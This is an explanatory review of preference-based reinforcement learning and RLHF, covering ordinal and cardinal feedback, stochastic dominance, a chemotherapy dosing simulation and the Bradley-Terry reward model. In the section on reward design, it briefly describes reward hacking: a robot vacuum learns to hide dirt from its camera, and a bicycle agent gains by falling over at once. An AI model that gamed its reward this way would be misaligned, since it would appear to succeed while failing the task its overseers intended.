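# Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning and the Case for Comparisons over Scalar Rewards

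## Rewards, rankings and what separates them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that indicates how well it is doing. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent still learns by trial and error, but the feedback comes from a person, or a program standing in for one, who judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a move from absolute to relative utility values, where a utility is a number for how good an outcome is to someone. Researchers developed the idea in the early 2010s, mostly on small control problems. Its best-known form today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard part of training language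 models after the release of ChatGPT.

The usual argument for replacing scalar rewards with comparisons is that people can rank outcomes more faithfully than they can score them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states flatly that nobody can give a paragraph of text a meaningful score, but an evaluator can reliably pick the better of two responses. Experiments can test both claims. A drawback of comparisons is that a ranking contains less information than a set of scores, and reinforcement learning makes heavy use of numbers.

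### A thermostat that learns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the agent's current situation, here the temperature of the room. The actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state, and a sensible one here is "heater on below 70, off otherwise." At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off more or less at random, and the temperature swings wildly. It learns which actions bring more reward only over many attempts.

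A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the room passes through 65, 67, 69 and 71 degrees, and the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, which here is 2. Many formulations give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step before it. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 1.54.

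The same policy can produce many different trajectories. Somebody opens a window, or the night is colder than the last one, or the policy itself involves some randomness. Each policy π therefore gives every possible trajectory a probability. The agent's goal is the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average return weighted by those probabilities:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

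Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and E is the average over the trajectories that π produces.

Language models fit a simpler version of this scheme. The state is a prompt and the action is the whole response. The run then ends, because in the standard set-up the response does not affect the next prompt. The whole response receives one reward, usually without discounting. A trajectory is therefore usually one response, and the expected return is the average reward across prompts and responses.

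### Who supplies the reward

In the textbook account, the environment supplies the reward and the agent's designer does not choose it. Games come close to this, since a chess program wins or loses and an Atari game keeps its own score. Some work on language models also comes close. In what Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, models train on tasks whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

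In the thermostat example, the designer has to choose the reward. Giving a 1 only when the temperature is within a two-degree band makes 69 degrees exactly as good as 70, and 67 exactly as bad as 40. For harder tasks, the designer has much less to guide that choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would write that function.

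A human rater can take over the designer's job by judging the behaviour, but not for every step of training. Christiano and colleagues point out that these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes direct human grading far too expensive. Their solution, now the common one, is a reward model, which learns from a sample of human judgements to predict a score for any outcome and then supplies the reward for the rest of training. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The agent still maximises a number, but the person no longer has to provide one.

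A rater can give a score or a comparison. A score is a number or grade for one outcome on its own. Lambert's sample scale for responses, for example, runs from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A comparison is a judgement that one of two outcomes is better or that they tie. Christiano and colleagues also let raters say that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data. Lambert reports that developers of language models commonly train on comparisons and keep any scores they collect as supplementary information. Researchers disagree about whether this is the right choice.

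### Ordinal and cardinal feedback

Part of the answer depends on what a rater's numbers mean. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) proposed testing this by finding which changes to the numbers preserve everything the scale can do. The hardness scale for minerals only ranks them, so replacing the grades 1, 2, 3 with 1, 50, 51 loses nothing, because the harder mineral still has the larger number. Temperature scales allow far fewer changes. Converting Centigrade to Fahrenheit means multiplying by a positive constant and adding another, which keeps equal differences equal, whereas squaring the readings would make them unequal.

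Applied to feedback, the test gives two definitions. Feedback is ordinal when it carries only order, so that any increasing relabelling of the utilities fits it equally well. Feedback is cardinal when the sizes of differences carry meaning as well. The only permissible relabelling is then

u′ = a·u + b, with a > 0,

which changes the unit (a) and shifts the zero (b). What survives every such change is the ratio between differences. If the step from C up to B is nine times the step from B up to A, it is nine times as large on every version of the scale. In reinforcement learning the shift applies to the return of a whole trajectory. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a different matter when runs vary in length, since a longer run collects the constant more often.

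Cardinal utilities alone don't show whether two people value an option equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two people who rank three holiday destinations alike and have the same cardinal utilities. The top destination may still be a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other. Adding up values from several raters therefore requires a further assumption about a common unit.

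For a finite set of outcomes, utilities that represent someone's preferences exist exactly when those preferences are complete (the person can compare every pair, if only to call it a tie) and transitive (someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C). Completeness is the more doubtful of the two. One example in the encyclopedia is whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Wirth and colleagues note that judging trajectories on several criteria at once can produce a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs may be incomparable. A set of comparisons can leave those pairs unranked, but giving every trajectory a numerical score means that each pair is either ranked or tied.

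Scores don't always provide cardinal information, and comparisons can provide more than ordinal information. A rater who gives one response five stars and another one star has rarely judged the first to be five times as good, or the step from one star to two to be equal to the step from four to five. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise this objection to ordinary rating scales in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They ask raters how much money they would pay to replace one response with another, a comparison that also measures the size of the preference.

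### Where order runs out

Suppose two users ask a language model for the same computer program, and three results are possible. Program A handles every case, program B handles most of them, and program C does not run. Both users rank A over B over C, but their utilities differ. The first user finds B nearly as useful as A, so the utilities (10, 9, 0) describe that user well. The second needs every case covered and has almost no use for B, so the utilities are (10, 1, 0).

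Now take two policies. One writes B every time. The other writes A half the time and C half the time.

| | Utilities of A, B, C | B for certain | Even chance of A or C | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 10, 9, 0 | 9 | 5 | B every time |
| Second user | 10, 1, 0 | 1 | 5 | the gamble |

The users rank every pair of programs the same way but disagree about which policy is better. As long as each of them answers consistently, more comparisons between single programs won't reveal the difference, because a ranking determines choices between certain outcomes but not choices under risk.

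A cardinal relabelling doesn't change the user's choice. Doubling the first user's utilities and adding 3 gives (23, 21, 3), so B for certain is now worth 21 and the gamble 13, and the user still prefers B. The two users also differ in the risk they would accept. The first would take the gamble only if the chance of A were above 90%, the second as soon as it passed 10%. Decision theorists measure utility this way, using choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes depend on known probabilities.

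A ranking of outcomes is enough to settle some risky choices. For anyone who ranks A over C, a 60% chance of A is better than a 50% chance if the alternative is C in both cases. More generally, one policy is better than another if, for every outcome level, it is at least as likely to reach or exceed that level, and for at least one level it is more likely. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. With real policies, often neither dominates the other, because a change in training improves some outcomes and worsens others.

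This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy is a lottery over trajectories, and its expected return is the average return over that lottery. The same difficulty arises without chance when a new version of a language model answers one prompt much better and two others slightly worse. Judging the new version overall requires weighing the one improvement against the two losses, and a record of one win and two losses does not contain the weights.

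Stevens had already pointed out that the item at the median of a data set stays there under every order-preserving relabelling, while the item at the mean is sure to stay there only if the relabelling is linear. He granted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results and did not want to outlaw it. He said the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. For an agent that learns from comparisons, the size of that error may well differ from task to task.

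### Five positions

Researchers have drawn at least five conclusions about what to ask people for, and what to do with the answers.

1. Designers should avoid invented reward numbers: where the environment supplies no number, an agent should learn from order, which, as Wirth and colleagues argue, does not depend on arbitrary choices of reward.
2. Comparisons measure a hidden reward: Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as an unseen quantity behind people's judgements and estimate it with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one outcome to another depends on the difference between their hidden values.
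3. The comparisons themselves are what an agent should optimise, for example by raising its win rate, the probability that people prefer its outcomes to those of a rival drawn from a given population, without assuming any hidden score.
4. Feedback must include magnitudes, because, as Whitfill and Slocum argue, no method that relies on order alone can always find the policy that people like best.
5. Graded or mixed feedback works best, whether it combines scores with comparisons or, as in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), asks raters how strongly they prefer one response and fits the reward model to those levels.

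Much of the disagreement concerns reliability. Rankings carry less information than scores, but they may still be the better choice if people, and the language models that increasingly judge in their place, compare much more consistently than they score.

A second dispute is whether comparisons really lack information about the strength of preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) accepts that a single comparison mainly shows which option is preferred, but maintains that the usual training methods often pick up strength implicitly. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that the strengths inferred this way are the right ones.

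Scores and comparisons both leave open whether the preference a person states is what that person wants. Lambert notes that how an interface displays the options can influence which one people prefer.

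## The view that reward numbers are often invented

In some tasks, the designer can base the reward on a measurement, such as how long people wait for a lift or how far a robot learning to walk gets. In other tasks, the designer has to make up a number. In 2009, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose chemotherapy doses for simulated cancer patients. They had to decide what reward the agent should receive when a patient died, and they settled on −60.

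Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, called this "a rather arbitrary number" and argued that such rewards in medicine will always be open to dispute. They proposed that the agent learn from comparisons, which they considered more natural and often easier to obtain. A year later the same four researchers formalized the idea in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012). In one of their examples, from football, a corner is better than a throw-in but worse than a goal, and the differences are hard to quantify.

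They also argued that the agent can often do without the missing numbers. A ranking of the actions available in a given situation is enough to identify the best one, and it also shows which others come close and are worth trying. This is consistent with the earlier point that a ranking of outcomes cannot settle risky choices, because a correct ranking of actions already accounts for everything that might follow from each action. The difficulty shifts to whoever supplies the ranking. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that comparing actions by their long-term results is demanding because the expert has to know what those results will be.

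### Experts who can rank but not score

Robotics researchers reached a similar position at the same time. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train swarms, which are large groups of small and possibly unreliable robots. A swarm's designer may know what the group should achieve but not how each robot should behave. The designer can't demonstrate the right behaviour either, because the robots have different bodies and senses from a person's. In a follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), they added that the designer can hardly write a reward function but can often rank what the robots do.

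Their 2011 method repeats four steps. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks it against the earlier ones. A program then learns from the rankings to estimate how good any policy is, and the robot uses the estimate to search for a new policy to demonstrate. The expert doesn't have to know how to solve the task, only to tell which of two attempts came closer.

They tested this in a simulator, with a formula in place of the expert. In one task, a robot with short-range infrared sensors had to cross a maze. The formula ranked a run higher if it got closer to the target or reached it sooner, and counted differences under 50 units of distance or 50 time steps as ties. On average, the robot reached the target after 39 demonstrations. A version that used only the expert's answers, with no learned estimate, needed 140. When two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together,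 the method was about ten times faster than the version without the estimate.

These results show that a learned estimate lets the method learn more from a small number of comparisons. They are weak evidence that reward numbers are often invented, because in both tasks the researchers could write a formula for success, and they used it to generate the simulated expert's preferences. The estimate is also a number, so the method partly fits the view that comparisons measure a hidden reward.

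Fürnkranz and colleagues found a source of human judgements in chess commentary. Commentators mark moves with standard symbols, which run from ?? for a blunder through ?, ?!, !? and ! to !! for an excellent move. Another set of symbols grades positions, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. In one annotated game, the commentator marks Black's thirteenth move, queen to g6, with "?". The commentator also marks two alternatives, giving "?!" to moving a pawn to a5 and "??" to capturing on c2 with the knight, because the capture leaves Black clearly lost. A program can tell from these symbols that the pawn move is the best of the three and the capture the worst, but not what share of games Black would win after each.

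In chess, the grade of a move can differ from the grade of the position it leads to. A brilliant move may be the only way to avoid immediate defeat and still leave the player in a poor position, while a bad move may miss a checkmate but leave the player in a good position. It therefore makes sense to compare two moves only when they are made from the same position.

Strictly speaking, these symbols are scores, since the commentator grades each move separately. They rank moves without showing how much better one is than another, and a program turns them into comparisons by checking which of two grades is higher. Wirth and colleagues point out that comparisons can't be turned back into grades, because comparisons alone don't show which grade each item should have. The chess example therefore supports ordinal feedback in general but doesn't show that people should compare rather than grade.

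Fürnkranz and colleagues had not yet trained a program on chess annotations. Their algorithm judged actions by simulating what happens next, which is unreliable in chess when the simulated players are weak. In the doctoral dissertation *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth (2017) later used annotated games to learn a function that evaluates positions, and concluded that noise is the biggest problem with human preferences.

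### Four problems of reward design

In 2017, Wirth and colleagues noted that small changes in the relative sizes of rewards can lead to very different behaviour, and listed four reasons why good rewards are hard to design.

The best known problem is reward hacking, in which an agent collects the reward without doing the task. In their example, a robotic vacuum cleaner is rewarded when its camera no longer detects any dirt, so it may learn to cover the dirt up.

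Designers often shape a reward to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and these purposes can conflict. Wirth's dissertation gives the example of an agent that has to keep a bicycle upright for 500 steps. A reward of 1 for every upright step defines the goal exactly. A penalty for leaning gives more guidance, and it seemed better suited to the task in Wirth's trials. But the agent might then do best by throwing the bicycle to the ground at once, because one large penalty can be smaller than the sum of hundreds of small ones.

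Some tasks seem to call for infinite rewards. If nothing could justify a patient's death, the penalty for it should be infinite, but standard algorithms cannot calculate with infinite values. Wirth observes that any finite value fixes how many patients the treatment must cure to justify one death. If a cure earned 15 points and a death lost 60, four cures would cancel out one death, and a treatment that cured five patients for each one it killed would count as better than doing nothing.

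The last problem is trading off several objectives. To combine them into a single reward, the designer has to choose their weights before training begins, and may not know the right ones. In practice, designers try several sets of weights and see which one produces behaviour they like.

Wirth and colleagues argue that preferences free the designer from choosing arbitrary reward values, shaping rewards and fixing trade-offs in advance. They don't include reward hacking in that list, and comparisons alone would not prevent it, because a judge who saw only the robot's camera images would also prefer the room where the dirt was hidden.

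Learning from comparisons also requires guidance early in training. Akrour and colleagues found that randomly generated policies usually do nothing interesting, which makes them hard to rank. They therefore began with one policy that took the robot through as many different sensor readings as possible, and a second that differed from the first as much as possible. In their experiments, starting this way made little difference after the first few steps. Ranking may be harder in a task where nearly every early attempt fails in the same way, since the expert can then only call the attempts tied.

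### From ordered trajectories to ordered policies

The 2012 framework lets an agent learn without numeric rewards. It starts with a partial order on trajectories, so the judge may leave some pairs uncompared.

The next step is to order policies. Without returns there are no averages to compare, so Fürnkranz and colleagues use stochastic dominance, in a generalised form that the mathematician Massey proposed in 1987 for partial orders. For each trajectory σ, let σ↑ be the set of all trajectories at least as good as σ. A policy that gives the trajectories probabilities P then dominates one that gives them probabilities P′ if

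P(σ↑) ≥ P′(σ↑) for every σ.

In words, whatever trajectory σ one takes as the standard, the first policy is at least as likely to meet it.

Their example has four trajectories. A is the worst, D is the best, and B and C lie between them. The judge cannot compare B with C.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under P | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability under P′ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
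| Chance of at least this under P | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least this under P′ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The chance of "at least B" is the chance of B plus the chance of D. C does not count, because the judge has not said that C is as good as B. In all four columns, the chance under P is at least as high as under P′, so P dominates P′, even though nobody has compared B with C or said how much better D is than A.

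This version of the test can rank one policy above another when the order doesn't justify it. Suppose one policy produces D half the time and A half the time, and another produces B half the time and C half the time. Both have a 0.5 chance of "at least B" and a 0.5 chance of "at least C", and only the first can produce D, so the first dominates. But if A is a disaster and B and C are nearly as good as D, anyone with those values would choose the second policy, which never produces A. The test misses this because it doesn't compare the chance of getting any of B, C or D, which is 0.5 under the first policy and 1 under the second. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe their choice of sets as one reasonable option among several. A stricter test would check every set that, for each outcome in it, also contains every outcome at least as good. It would leave these two policies, and many others, unranked.

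The order on policies is partial, so there may be no single best policy. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy dominates it, and many policies can be optimal.

The final step is to rank the actions available in a given situation. An action is in the top group if at least one undominated policy takes it. Removing all the undominated policies and repeating the test on the rest gives the second group, and so on. The result is a ranking with ties. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open under what conditions an agent that learns such local rankings is guaranteed to reach a policy that is optimal overall.

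### Comparing two actions at a time

Their algorithm, preference-based policy iteration, does not calculate this ranking directly. It estimates it by simulation, starting from a random policy and a sample of situations:

1. In each situation the program tries every action in a simulator, follows the current policy to the end of the run, and repeats this many times.
2. It compares the actions in pairs, and whenever the difference is statistically clear it records that one is better than the other in that situation.
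3. It trains a separate model for each pair of actions to predict which is better in a new situation. The models vote, and the votes put all the actions in order.
4. The new policy takes the top-ranked action, and the cycle begins again with that policy.

An earlier method by Lagoudakis and Parr (2003) used the same kind of simulation but recorded only the best action, and only when it was clearly better than every other. Suppose that, of four actions, the first clearly beats the third, the second clearly beats the fourth, and neither of the first two clearly beats the other. The earlier method records nothing here, while the pairwise method records at least two comparisons from the same simulations.

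The loss grows with the number of actions, because situations with one clearly best action become rarer. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured it on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart (the inverted pendulum) and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. They divided the same range of forces into three, five or nine actions and counted the situations that yielded any training data.

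| Task | Number of actions | Usable situations, best action only | Usable situations, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Car in a valley | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| | 9 | 15% | 54% |

Nine actions form 36 pairs, and on the pendulum the pairwise method obtained about 20 comparisons from an average situation, while the earlier method obtained about two. The pairwise method also produced successful policies more often. Its success rate stayed roughly constant as the number of actions grew, while the earlier method's fell. A third version used the same voting models but only comparisons that included a clear best action, and its success rate fell too. The improvement therefore came from the additional comparisons, not the type of model.

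The experiment shows that discarding comparisons is wasteful, but it is not evidence against numerical rewards, because both tasks used them. The agent received 1 for each step the pole stayed above the horizontal and −1 for each step the car remained in the valley, and the program compared actions by their average returns. A method that estimated a return for every action would also have kept the lower-ranked actions.

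### Chemotherapy without a price on death

The chemotherapy study is the one in which the researchers gave up the numerical reward. They took over the simulated patients of Zhao and colleagues. A patient has a tumour of a certain size and a certain level of toxicity, which stands for how ill the treatment has made them. Every month for six months the agent chooses a dose. A higher dose shrinks the tumour and raises toxicity. The two also feed on each other, since a larger tumour adds to toxicity and higher toxicity speeds the tumour's growth. The risk of death at any moment is

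λ = exp(−4 + tumour size + toxicity).

A patient has about a 13% chance of dying during a month with both values at 1, and about a 63% chance with both at 2.

The reward in the 2009 study needed four threshold values and eight utility scores, among them the −60 for death. Zhao and colleagues had themselves noticed that these twelve numbers strongly influenced the results. Cheng and colleagues replaced all of them with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment:

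- If the patient survives one course and dies in the other, the course with the survivor is better.
- If the patient dies in both, the two are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one is better only if it is at least as good on two measures, the highest toxicity during the six months and the size of the tumour at the end, and strictly better on one of them.

A course with a peak toxicity of 2 and a final tumour size of 1 is therefore better than one with 3 and 1.5. The first course is incomparable with one that has a peak toxicity of 1 and a final tumour size of 2.

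For training, the researchers simulated 1,000 patients with initial tumour size and toxicity between 0 and 2. The agent could choose a low (0.1), medium (0.4) or high (0.7) dose, or the maximum acceptable dose (1.0), which they called extreme. They left out a dose of zero because doctors commonly keep patients on some amount of the drug to prevent a relapse. To compare two doses for a patient, the program simulated ten pairs of treatments, with one treatment in each pair starting with the first dose and the other starting with the second. It recorded a preference when one dose won significantly more of the comparisons.

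They then tested the learned policy on 200 new simulated patients, alongside four that each gave a fixed dose and one that chose doses at random. Average toxicity was highest under the extreme dose, followed by the high dose, random dosing, the learned policy, the medium dose and the low dose. Tumour size was in the reverse order, so no policy beat another on both measures.

The learned policy did have one advantage over random monthly dosing. Suppose a hospital assigns each patient by lot to one of the constant doses and keeps them on it. By varying the odds, the hospital can reach any average toxicity and tumour size between those of the constant doses. Some such lottery gives both lower toxicity and smaller tumours than random monthly dosing, but none matches the learned policy on both measures.

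In the 2012 paper, the researchers also calculated each test patient's chance of surviving the whole treatment and ranked the six policies accordingly. The learned policy had the lowest death rate, and they reported the differences as statistically significant at the 5% level.

This is a good result for an agent that was never given a reward value for death, but the study does not compare it with an agent trained on the original reward. A policy that adjusts the dose to the patient should do better than one that gives everyone the same dose, and Zhao and colleagues' agent also adjusted the dose. The study therefore shows that an agent can learn a sensible policy without the twelve numbers, but not that those numbers made the earlier policy worse.

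### What happened to the trade-offs

In this study, the researchers wrote the comparison rule and a program applied it. The rule has an advantage over the old reward because it needs no scale. Measuring tumours in different units, or stretching the toxicity scale at one end, would not change its results. But it still depends on the researchers' choices, such as judging toxicity by its peak instead of its average. Because no doctor or patient compared anything, the study cannot support the claim that people find comparisons easier to give.

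The larger difficulty is that the rule left so much undecided. All four constant doses were undominated, including the lowest and the highest, so a doctor could not use the rule to decide whether to treat a patient gently or aggressively, which is the main decision in choosing a dose. The −60 and the eleven other numbers were arbitrary, but they did produce an answer.

Counting comparisons also reintroduced a trade-off. Suppose that in nine of ten simulated pairs dose X leaves the patient slightly better off than dose Y on both measures, and that in the tenth pair the patient on dose X dies. The program records X as the better dose, by nine to one, because it counts the death no more heavily than a small setback. Generalised stochastic dominance would have left the two doses unranked, but the experiment relied on the count. The effect is probably small in this simulation, because the risk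 of death rises with tumour size and toxicity, so a dose that does better on both will usually kill fewer patients too. This may not hold in other tasks.

Wirth and colleagues describe a more general form of the problem. When no policy can satisfy all the recorded preferences, choosing one requires deciding how much each preference should count. They suggest that preferences about high-risk behaviour might deserve more weight when the aim is to prevent major accidents. They reported in 2017 that every available method gave all preferences the same weight. Equal weights are also chosen numbers, though they are easier to overlook than a reward of −60.

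Defenders of the approach can reply that it is more honest to leave a trade-off open than to invent one. A list of undominated treatments shows a doctor and a patient what they would give up by choosing one over another. A designer who sets a reward of −60 settles that trade-off before the patient arrives, in a formula where it is hard to see. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010) developed methods of this kind for clinical trial data. They keep several reward functions separate and find all the actions that no other action dominates.

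Their work also shows that a designer can leave a trade-off open without using comparisons, by giving tumour size and toxicity separate numbers without adding them up. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that specialised algorithms would presumably handle such cases better than their general one. The objection to invented numbers is strongest against the weights that combine several goals into one reward, and weaker against measuring each goal on its own scale.

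The reply also depends on a person being there to choose. The learned chemotherapy policy had to give every patient one dose every month, and its voting models ranked all four doses even where the outcomes were incomparable under the rule. In those cases the choice depended on how the models happened to generalise, but critics of the earlier study could at least see the reward of −60 and argue for a different figure.

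Designers still write rewards of this kind. In *Double Q‐Learning for Intelligent Multi‐Drug Scheduling in Cancer Chemotherapy Optimisation*, Alizade and Hajipour (2026) trained an agent to choose daily doses of three drugs for a simulated tumour. Their reward is the weighted proportional reduction in the tumour minus the weighted toxicity above a fixed limit, with the weights expressing how much the designers care about each. In their simulations, the agent almost eliminated the tumour and kept toxicity within the limit. The exact weights may matter little when an agent can meet both goals almost completely, but they matter most when it has to sacrifice one goal for the other.

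Few later researchers kept the partial orders from 2012. Abdelkareem and colleagues report that most methods in their review compare whole trajectories, and that many use the comparisons to estimate a utility function, which again gives every outcome a number.

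## The view that comparisons measure a hidden reward

Most RLHF systems assume that a person comparing two outcomes already values each to some degree, even if they could not put a number on it. If someone prefers response A to response B, A probably has the higher value, and many such comparisons can be used to estimate by how much. On this view, a scalar reward still exists, and comparisons measure it with less noise than scores do. The idea comes from psychology and is several decades older than reinforcement learning.

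### Measuring with inconsistent answers

The psychologist Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. A judge who compares the same two samples on several occasions may not always prefer the same one. Thurstone supposed that each sample produces an impression of quality that varies around a typical level, and that the judge picks whichever impression is higher at that moment. The judge nearly always gives the same answer when the two typical levels are far apart, and the answers become more evenly divided as the levels get closer. The proportion of answers favoring each sample therefore indicates the distance between the levels.

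In the simplest version, which he called Case V, all impressions vary independently, by the same amount, and follow a bell curve. The distance between the typical levels S₁ and S₂ is then

S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × z,

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion. If a judge prefers the first sample 73% of the time, z is about 0.61 and the samples are 0.87 units apart. At 95%, z is about 1.64 and the distance is 2.33. The unit is the spread of a single impression, and the zero point is arbitrary.

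Thurstone called this scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not claim to have found it in anyone's head. Christiano and colleagues are similarly careful, writing that one can view the reward as a latent factor that explains a person's judgements. The mathematics requires only the weaker claim that people choose as if they were comparing hidden values with some error.

### The Bradley-Terry model

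RLHF mostly uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, a close relative of Thurstone's. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that his interest came from taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire if they judge many samples at once. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the same formula back to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928.

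If A and B have the hidden values u(A) and u(B), the chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))] = σ(u(A) − u(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. Solving for the gap gives

u(A) − u(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the chance of preferring A.

| How often the judge prefers A | Implied gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
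| 88% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between values. Values of 7 and 6 imply a 73% preference for the first option, and so do 107 and 106. Multiplying the values does change the predictions. Doubling 7 and 6 to 14 and 12, for example, raises the preference to 88%. The judge's inconsistency therefore sets the unit of value, which is the gap at which the judge picks the better option 73% of the time.

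This gives the hidden-reward view an answer to the problem of the two users who both ranked program A over B over C. If their utilities are in the model's unit, the user with utilities (10, 9, 0) would choose A over B only 73% of the time, and B over C almost always. The user with utilities (10, 1, 0) would choose A over B almost always, and B over C only 73% of the time. Their rankings are the same, but they waver over different pairs. A judge who never wavered would reveal only the order of their preferences. Researchers also dispute whether wavering is a good guide to the size of a preference.

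Statisticians have derived the formula from several simpler principles. Hamilton and colleagues describe one derivation that requires the odds to multiply. If a judge prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the judge must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Only the Bradley-Terry model meets this condition for every set of items. They also say that the model usually fits data about as well as Thurstone's.

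### Fitting the values to data

Statisticians estimate the hidden values by finding those that make the observed answers most probable. Bradley illustrates this with a taste test of four versions of a product. With version 1 set at zero, the fitted values are 1.57 for version 2, 0.75 for version 3 and 0.28 for version 4.

| Pair | Comparisons | Share that preferred the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
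|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 140 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 and 3 | 63 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 and 4 | 58 | 81% | 78% |
| 3 and 1 | 54 | 72% | 68% |
| 4 and 1 | 57 | 60% | 57% |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | – | 62% |

Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but the fitted values predict what the result would be. The other rows also provide a test, because three free numbers have to account for five percentages. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer testing well. When it did not, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

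Even if a set of values fits each judge's choices, values fitted to the pooled choices can mislead about the group. In a small example from the 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, comparing each pair of diets five times. One judge chose diets 2 and 3 seven times each and diet 1 only once. The other chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. The pooled totals are 8 for diet 1, 12 for diet 2 and 10 for diet 3, which suggests that the diets hardly matter, although the judges disagreed sharply about diet 1. Thurstone had warned that treating a group as a single judge was safe only if prejudices did not split the group. RLHF data sets usually combine answers from many raters, so the resulting reward may not match any one rater's preferences.

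### From comparisons to a reward model

The taste test had four items, and each could have its own value. A reward model also has to assign values to behaviour that nobody has compared, so it is usually a neural network, written here as r. Training adjusts the network's parameters to fit the comparisons.

Suppose a rater prefers outcome w (the winner) to outcome l (the loser). The model gives this answer the probability σ(r(w) − r(l)). If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole data set is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the most probable fit into the smallest loss:

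loss = −Σ log σ(r(w) − r(l)).

An answer adds 0.31 to the loss if the network rates the winner one unit above the loser, 0.69 if it rates them equally, and 1.31 if it rates the winner one unit below.

If 100 raters compare A with B and 73 prefer A, the loss for this pair depends only on the gap d between the network's values for A and B:

−73 log σ(d) − 27 log σ(−d).

If raters prefer one outcome to another 73% of the time, the expected loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.73, where d is the gap between the two outcomes' rewards, so the network learns a gap of about 1. In practice, raters compare most pairs only once, so the network can learn a moderate gap only because it gives similar values to similar outcomes and raters disagree across many similar pairs.

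To compare trajectories, Christiano and colleagues put the sum of the rewards along each one into the formula. If the learning thermostat has one run with rewards 0, 0, 1, 1 and another with 0, 0, 0, 1, the sums are 2 and 1, and the formula predicts that a rater will prefer the warmer run 73% of the time. The rater judges each run as a whole, so the network has to learn from many runs which steps deserve the credit.

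### Learning from short clips

Christiano and colleagues turned these formulas into a method for training neural networks in 2017. Their agents are small by current standards, but RLHF with a reward model still follows the same outline:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a program cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.
2. The program shows a person two clips at a time. The person picks the better one or declares a tie, which counts as half a win for each.
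3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. The improved policy produces new clips, and the cycle continues.

The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. To choose the questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the person those on which the three models disagreed most. In some tasks, this attempt to save human effort worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

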